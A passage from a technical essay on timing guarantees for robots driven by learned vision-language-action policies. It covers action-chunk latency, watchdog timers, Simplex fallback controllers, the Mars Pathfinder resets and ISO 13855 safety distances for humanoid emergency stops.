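| Latency minus motion left | +37 ms | −875 ms | −700 ms |
| Pause per inference | 39 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Success rate | 36% | 48% | 66% |

With short chunks, the arm ran out of actions during most inferences, so it stood still for 1.7 seconds per trial. With long chunks, it never paused after the first inference.

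The reserve was smaller than the figure in the third row because the robot waits after receiving a chunk before requesting the next one. The standard model's 40-action chunks arrived with about 35 usable actions, and the arm carried out 20 of them before the next chunk replaced the rest. The remaining 15 would last about 500 ms, not 875 ms. The same calculation for RACE gives about 400 ms.

The measurements also show that timing only the model is misleading. With short chunks, the server that ran the model took 100 ms of the 271 ms, while capturing the camera images took 122 ms.

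### Commands that are on time but out of date

In the 50 Hz example, if someone moves the part just after the camera takes the picture for an inference, the robot cannot react for 700 ms. That inference delivers its chunk at 200 ms, but the chunk is based on the part's old position. The next inference starts at 500 ms and delivers its chunk at 700 ms. By then, the joint controller has sent 700 commands, all on time.

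A command can take effect before its deadline and still be based on an old observation. In this robot, the image behind a joint command is 200 ms old just after a switch and almost 700 ms old just before the next. This age is the same quantity as the data age of a chain of programs, and checking joint deadlines does not reveal it. Detecting commands based on images that are too old would require a log of when the camera took the image behind each command, and the designers would have to set a limit on the image's age.

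Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, analyse this delay for an event that can happen at any moment. The reaction time is then equally likely to take any value between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is the inference latency. The maximum is the latency plus the interval between the starts of two inferences, which in synchronous execution includes the pause. For a latency of 200 ms and 20 ms per action:

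| Execution | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 25 actions per chunk | 200 ms | 550 ms | 900 ms |
| Asynchronous, 25 actions per chunk | 200 ms | 450 ms | 700 ms |
| Asynchronous, 10 actions per chunk | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |

Removing the pauses shortens the average reaction time by only half the inference latency. Starting inferences more often helps more, until the model is running all the time.

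Lu and colleagues also shorten the latency itself. Models normally refine every action in a chunk over the same number of steps, typically ten, although the robot needs the first action long before the last. Lu's group found that early actions are close to their final values after a few steps. Their method finishes the first action in one step and sends it to the robot while the model refines the rest.

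The tenfold saving applies only to the refinement steps. When Yu, Kim and colleagues timed π0.5 on another graphics processor, processing the images and the instruction took 53.5 ms and the ten refinement steps took 30.8 ms. Cutting ten steps to one would reduce the total inference time by about a third.

Long chunks make reactions slower. With the mean latencies, the same formula gives the standard model a longest reaction time in the bowl experiment of about 0.54 s with 10-action chunks and 0.95 s with 40-action chunks. The arm that never paused was therefore slower to react. It still succeeded more often, but nothing in the task required a quick reaction. Real-time chunking can slow reactions further because it pulls the new chunk towards the old plan. Qu and colleagues criticise methods that continue the previous motion for this reason.

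### Robots with several learned layers

Some designers split the policy so that its fast part does not wait for its slow part. In Yan and colleagues' design, a large module interprets the images and the instruction at a low rate, while a smaller one computes actions from the latest interpretation and the current joint state. On a server, the undivided model ran at 3.4 inferences per second and the action module at 35.6, which is enough for the robot's 20 Hz loop. Success on the six real tasks rose from 78% to 93%.

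That design reacts quickly to the robot's own movements but not to the scene, because visual information reaches the action module only through the slow module. If the part moves, the robot can send several commands based on current joint angles but an old view of the part.

Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation*, control a Franka arm with a planner that revises the task about once every ten seconds, a vision-language model that updates its interpretation about twice a second, and an action module that supplies 15 actions per second. The action module has its own view of the current images. It also receives the age of the interpretation and was trained to work with old ones. The arm's 1 kHz interface runs about 67 cycles for each action.

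Even here, where the policy uses current images, it does not use a new one at every step. In one of the simulated test suites, the robot carried out eight actions from each chunk, so more than half a second passed before the policy used a new image.

Learned control can also extend into the fast loop. Figure's Helix 02 uses a network with 10 million parameters for its 1 kHz layer, so a hard real-time guarantee also requires a bound on that network's execution time. Such a bound is more realistic for a network this small than for a VLA model with billions of parameters.

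### What remains of the hard guarantee

In a robot with a conventional joint controller, engineers can still prove that every joint command arrives on time and, under the usual assumptions, that the arm stays close to its targets. Neither proof covers how old the targets are or whether they are sensible.

The published latency figures for the policy are mostly averages. Yu, Kim and colleagues report mean latencies, and Lu and colleagues treat latency as a constant to simplify the analysis. Agouzoul gives the mean and the 95th percentile of 100 timed runs. For real-time chunking at inference time, the 95th percentile was 489 ms. That is only 11 ms below the 500 ms buffer in the example, and the slowest 5% of runs may have exceeded the buffer.

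Even if all 100 runs had finished in time, the true share of late runs could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A robot that starts an inference every 500 ms runs 7,200 an hour, so about 210 of them could be late. Calculated latencies don't provide a bound either. Agouzoul cites an estimate of 31 ms for a complete π0 inference, but the first stage alone took 46 ms on the same type of processor.

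If the buffer empties, a position-controlled arm can hold its last target and wait, much as it does in synchronous execution. For such an arm, the buffer condition is closer to a firm deadline than a hard one. A robot that has to keep its balance may fall if the buffer empties.

One recent method appears from its name to restore a guarantee. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, borrow from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine inside a safe set of states. Here, however, the constraint concerns the difference between the new chunk and the old one. If $E(t)$ is that difference, with more weight on the earliest actions, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 as the model generates the chunk, the method aims for

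$$E(t) \le E(0)\,(1-t)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the difference would fall to at most a quarter by the halfway point. The program computes the correction with a short formula instead of backpropagating through the network, which cuts inference time by more than 45% compared with real-time chunking. On the Kinetix tasks with a delay of 4 steps, it succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 61% for real-time chunking and 49% without correction.

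The constraint does not account for obstacles, forces or people. If the old chunk was heading towards someone's hand, the constraint would pull the new one in the same direction. Yu, Li and colleagues say that the inequality holds for an idealised version of the calculation and does not formally guarantee that the system stays within a set.

### Which tasks can wait

The usual defence of this arrangement is that the policy's decisions can wait. A shirt on a table stays where it is for half a second, and if a grasp fails, the robot can try again. The experiments with 200 ms of added latency support this for folding laundry and clearing dishes. The fast layer handles anything more urgent, such as joint control.

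The defence fails when the surroundings move on their own. Dey and colleagues tested grasping in simulation with objects whose motion changed unexpectedly during the reach. When such a change was scheduled in every trial, their policy succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 13% for a conventional VLA design. Up-to-date images clearly helped, but the robot still failed in most trials.

Near people, the longest reaction time matters more than the success rate. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about a metre in 700 ms. The warehouse robot that had 100 ms to start braking could not rely on the policy in the 50 Hz example, whose shortest reaction time is 200 ms. Yu, Kim and colleagues warn that longer chunks are riskier when a person enters the workspace, and call for safety monitoring, collision checking and human supervision. To protect that person, the monitoring has to run outside the policy,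 with its own sensor and a proven limit on its response time.

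## Detecting and containing a late cycle

A robot can be safe under a learned policy with no proven limit on its execution time if another part of the system detects a late command and takes over soon enough. That part then needs proven time limits, because it may not prevent harm if it also runs late.

### Noticing a late command

The simplest detector is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that restarts the computer or stops the machine when it runs out. The program keeps resetting the counter while it runs normally. If the program hangs or the operating system crashes, the resets stop and the counter runs out.

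*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) sets the watchdog by the worst-case response time rather than the deadline. Each critical program records when it finishes. Once its worst-case response time has passed, a monitoring program checks the record and resets the watchdog only if the critical program has finished. With a worst-case response time of 3 ms and a deadline of 10 ms, this leaves 7 ms to react before the command is late, whereas a watchdog set to 10 ms would leave none.

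An execution budget limits the processor time a program may use. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an operating system that counts the processor cycles each program uses and compares them with an expected value. The counting takes some processor time. Alternatively, the designer can give the safety programs a higher priority, so that an overrunning program cannot delay them for long. A budget counts only computation, so a program that is waiting for a message or a graphics processor stays within its budget no matter how late it is.

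Only the receiver can detect delays on the network. If messages carry sequence numbers, a receiver that gets 41, 42 and 44 can detect that 43 is missing, and a second 42 shows that the sender or the network repeated a message. PROFIsafe, the protocol in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, combines sequence numbers with a checksum and a watchdog, so the network does not have to be trusted.

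Each command has to carry the capture time of the camera image it is based on as well as a sequence number, because the sequence number does not show whether the image was old. Action chunks also need an expiry time. *Physical AI* describes a design in which a local fallback takes over if the old chunk runs out before a checked replacement arrives.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

In 1997 the computer of NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander reset itself on Mars because one program had missed a deadline. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the cause that December in an email, *What really happened on Mars?*

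A single processor controlled the spacecraft and exchanged data with the instruments over a bus in a repeating 125 ms cycle. In each cycle, a distribution program passed the new readings to other programs. Near the end of the cycle, a scheduling program prepared the next cycle's bus traffic and checked that the distribution program had finished.

The distribution program had the third-highest priority, so it should rarely have had to wait. But to deliver data to the weather instrument's low-priority program, it needed a software lock that the weather program sometimes held. On Mars, medium-priority programs interrupted the weather program while it held the lock. The distribution program then had to wait for all of them, a problem called priority inversion. When the scheduling program detected that the distribution program had not finished, the spacecraft reset the computer.

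The check on the distribution program's completion detected this. An execution budget for the program would have missed it, because the program was waiting rather than computing.

The reset restarted all the hardware and software and delayed the rest of the day's activities until the next day, but the lander kept the data it had already collected. A stationary lander could tolerate this response, and the team had also tested the software through multiple resets for the descent through the atmosphere. A robot that is carrying a load or keeping its balance may not survive a single reset.

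The reset also left the cause in place. Engineers reproduced the failure on Earth in less than 18 hours, using a tool that recorded the sequence of events. They then switched on priority inheritance, which temporarily raises a program holding a lock to the priority of the most urgent program waiting for that lock. Reeves writes that the team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and that prelaunch tests had not covered data rates as high as those on Mars.

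### Slowing down before stopping

A robot can also respond to lateness in stages. In *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010) give a rule for a mobile robot that sometimes fails to receive its sensor readings. The robot slows to half speed if one of three consecutive readings is missing and stops if two are missing. Their software can turn such rules into a controller that provably follows them, but it cannot check whether the rules are right. The printed formula for slowing down describes two missing readings instead of one. Combined with the stopping rule, it would require the robot to drive at half speed and stand still in the same cycle.

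Slowing down gives a robot much more time to start braking. The warehouse robot that had 100 ms at 2 m/s would have 950 ms at 1 m/s.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), distance rather than lateness triggered the stages. A neural network steered a rover, which could reach about 3 m/s, along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, a separate program limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. In the innermost zone the rover stopped, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program triggered a stop within one 100 ms sensor cycle.

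*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work with people. The monitor assesses the risk and picks the least restrictive response that the safety policy allows. Engineers can prove properties of this decision in a proof checker, but the formal model leaves out how data get from the sensors to the program. If a reading is half a second old, the decision may be provably correct for that reading but wrong for the current situation.

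### A fallback controller and its timing condition

Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design for upgrading industrial control software while it runs. It places a simple, verified fallback controller beside an untrusted one, and a monitor decides which controls the machine. The design relies on a recoverable region, a set of states from which the fallback can always keep the machine safe. The fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that the aircraft system Auto GCAS uses to prevent collisions with the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

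The monitor has to switch while the machine is still in the recoverable region. Suppose it reads the state $x$ and leaves the learned controller in charge. It cannot revise that decision until its next reading, one monitor period $T$ later. Let $M$ be the longest time from a reading to the monitor's decision, $F$ the longest time the fallback then needs to produce a command, including any wait for the processor, and $B$ the longest time the command takes to reach the motors. The learned controller may stay in charge only if

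$$T + M + F + B \le t_{\text{exit}}(x)$$

where $t_{\text{exit}}(x)$ is the shortest time in which any commands the motors can carry out could take the machine out of the recoverable region. If the condition fails, the monitor switches immediately, and the previous check has already ensured that there is enough time to do so.

For the unstable machine whose error grows at a rate $a$ of 10 per second, the worst command is full strength in the wrong direction. If $x$ is the error as a share of the largest recoverable one, then

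$$t_{\text{exit}}(x) = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{2}{1+x}$$

| $T + M + F + B$ | Largest error at which the learned controller may stay in charge |
|---|---|
| 4 ms | 92% of the recoverable limit |
| 22 ms | 60% |
| 50 ms | 21% |
| 70 ms | None |

With a total of 70 ms, the learned controller could never take over, even if the machine were perfectly upright. A slow monitor therefore reduces performance, because the fallback has to control the machine more of the time.

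The learned controller's execution time does not appear in the condition because the exit time already allows for the worst possible commands, and a missing command that leaves the motors at zero or at their last value is no worse. Only the monitor, the fallback and the path to the motors need proven time limits. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) likewise proves safety for robots while assuming nothing about the untrusted program's code except the range of its outputs.

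One condition for switching to a fallback controller covers the next two monitor periods, one until the next check and one in which the fallback is sure to run. In a drone example, the monitor runs every 150 ms, so the condition covers 300 ms, in which a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 1.5 m. The proof treats computation as instantaneous, so an engineer has to add the actual response times. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a simpler margin, the fastest possible change of state multiplied by the time step. For a robot that moves at up to 2 m/s and a total delay of 50 ms, the margin is 10 cm.

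Without a stricter condition for handing control back, the monitor would keep switching between controllers. Desai and colleagues require the robot to be in a state from which no command could make it unsafe within two periods. The original guarantee can then apply again, as it can after any verified return to a safe state.

Nesti and colleagues also tested the design on a Furuta pendulum. The monitor ran every 2 ms and switched to the fallback if the pendulum left the estimated recoverable region or if no new command had arrived from the neural network. In 10,000 measurements, the network's commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, against a control period of 4 ms. A margin of 0.02 ms would be poor evidence that the network always meets a hard deadline, but here a late command only activates the fallback. After a strong push, the monitor switched in time and the fallback steadied the pendulum.

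However, their monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee needs a prediction of the next state. They left it out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The pendulum results therefore show that the switch can work without guaranteeing that it always will.

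### When the fallback shares a processor or a bus

A fallback on the same processor as the learned controller can be late for the same reasons. Abdi and colleagues therefore run the fallback first in every cycle, at the highest priority. The fallback puts a safe command in the output buffer before the untrusted controller starts, so the command is already there if that controller overruns. A decision program runs last and replaces the fallback's command only if the untrusted controller's command is also safe.

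Priority alone is not enough if the two controllers share a lock, as Pathfinder showed. Two years earlier, Sha and colleagues had listed protection against unbounded priority inversion as an assumption of their design. Abdi and colleagues also assume in their ordering that the programs never block one another.

A crash of the operating system would still disable both controllers. In Abdi and colleagues' design, the watchdog then restarts the whole computer, which reloads its software from read-only memory and repeats the unfinished work. The restart and the repeated work must both finish before the deadline. If the critical program takes 3 ms per run and its deadline is 10 ms, the two runs leave at most 4 ms for the restart, far less than a Linux computer needs.

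Even an instantaneous restart can cause a missed deadline, because the programs have to repeat work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three programs that normally meet their deadlines. They take 1, 2 and 4 time units and have periods of 3, 8 and 22. After a restart just before time 10, all three have to start again, and the third has completed only three of its four units by its deadline at time 22.

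Separate hardware removes more of the shared causes. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) combined hardware and software so that protection would survive faults in the operating system and the processor, and tested the design on an inverted pendulum. Nesti and colleagues kept everything on one chip but gave the fallback its own processor core. They also used software that can partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. The bound on $F$ still has to include any remaining interference.

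A learned controller can also delay the fallback command on a shared bus. On the CAN bus with 135 µs messages, a fallback command with the highest priority arrives within 270 µs of joining the queue if there are no transmission errors. If the learned controller's messages have higher priority and it sends them continuously, the fallback command may never arrive. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network had no direct access to the motor bus and had to send its commands through the protected part of the system.

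The monitor can also be late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that a monitor may cause timing violations on small computers if it calculates reachable states during operation. Conditions computed in advance are faster to check but may be more conservative. The pendulum's monitor used such a condition, which took at most 0.4 µs to evaluate in the tests.

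Good average timing does not remove the need to detect and contain late cycles. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler for neural networks that was trained with heavy penalties for missing hard deadlines. Without its fallback, a certified schedule, the scheduler met 99.8% of those deadlines. At 100 such jobs a second, that would mean one miss every five seconds on average.

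### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

For most factory machines, the last resort is to cut power to the motors with electrical switches called contactors, which brings the machine to rest. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over and can injure the person the stop was meant to protect, so it has to stop while its motors and balance controller keep working.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the August 2026 feasibility study by engineers at Siemens, examines this problem with a Unitree G1 that moves small cubes in a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop command by radio. The timing budget has six parts:

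| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 40 ms |
| Radio link delivers the command | 39 ms measured, 192 ms before the watchdog trips |
| Robot receives the command | 20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 1,000 ms |

With the measured radio delay, the total is 1.12 s, which matches the study's worst case of about 1.1 s. A safe bound has to use the watchdog limit, which raises the total to 1.27 s. In 12 trials, the engineers interrupted communication in four ways, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 s.

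The mechanical stop takes up most of the time budget, so faster computers would barely help. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and an abrupt stop could make it fall. The balance controller is therefore the fallback, but it is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails. Certifying the parts outside the robot does not make up for this.

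### From response time to distance

ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices such as light curtains, converts response time into distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$S$ is the minimum distance between the device and the hazard, $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 m/s when walking), and $T$ is now the response time of the whole system. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it responds, and $Z$ is a supplementary distance.

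The humanoid's 1.12 s therefore requires 1.79 m before the other two terms are added, and 1.27 s requires 2.04 m. Both distances are longer than the short side of the cell. The humanoid study uses the previous edition's formula, which has a single extra term, but $K \times T$ is the same. If the robot is also walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s, it would cover up to another 0.56 m in 1.12 s.

The formula sets no maximum response time, so a slow system is acceptable if people are far enough away. ISO (2024) excludes falls caused by gravity from the standard's scope, so the calculation does not cover a humanoid that topples onto someone. The new edition adds a way to calculate changing distances for mobile machines, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

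EN ISO 13855 requires only modest evidence for $T$. Engineers who measure the response time use the highest of ten measurements, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. If all stops are alike and independent, the chance that the next one takes longer than all ten is one in eleven. Ten tests of a humanoid might also miss the point in its stride where stopping takes longest.

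Other safety standards are based on how likely the protection is to fail. According to the humanoid study, ISO 13849-1 rates a safety function by its structure, fault detection and rate of dangerous failures, and IEC 62061 has a parallel rating. The study cites a total of $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour for a conventional emergency stop with contactors, which qualifies for the highest rating. It gives no total for the humanoid because the failure rate of the robot's own part of the stop is unknown. The robot standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, does not solve this problem because it assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power.

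### The cost of false alarms

A tight limit detects problems early but also stops robots that are in no danger. If one cycle in a million is late, a 1 kHz robot has about 29 late cycles in an eight-hour shift. If each one triggers a stop and an operator needs two minutes to restart the robot, the factory loses almost an hour per shift. If the robot instead stops only when two of any 100 consecutive cycles are late, and late cycles are independent, it stops about once in 350 shifts. Before using this rule, engineers have to prove that the machine tolerates isolated late cycles. The Franka arm stops only after about 20 lost packets in a row, which also avoids many needless stops.

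The right limit also depends on the computer. In Yen and colleagues' EtherCAT test, an alarm for deviations above 100 µs would have sounded about once a second on the shared computer and never on the isolated one.

Alarms based on a robot's behaviour involve the same choice. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a monitor on an arm controlled by a VLA model. An alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the brakes. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. Of 180 runs with faults, 83 left the safe region when nothing stopped the arm. A monitor that stopped every faulty run would have ended 97 that stayed inside the safe region.

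Avoiding false alarms can weaken protection. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They considered this safe because the neural network could not command more than 1 m/s. In a later test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's output. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, but the size of the side zones had depended on the speed limit of the network they were supposed to guard against.

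A false alarm is a risk for a humanoid, because every sudden stop could make the robot fall. Lowering the radio watchdog's limit from 192 ms to the longest measured delay of 39 ms would let the light curtain stand 24 cm closer, but any slower message would stop the robot. The engineers have not yet measured how often needless stops occur.
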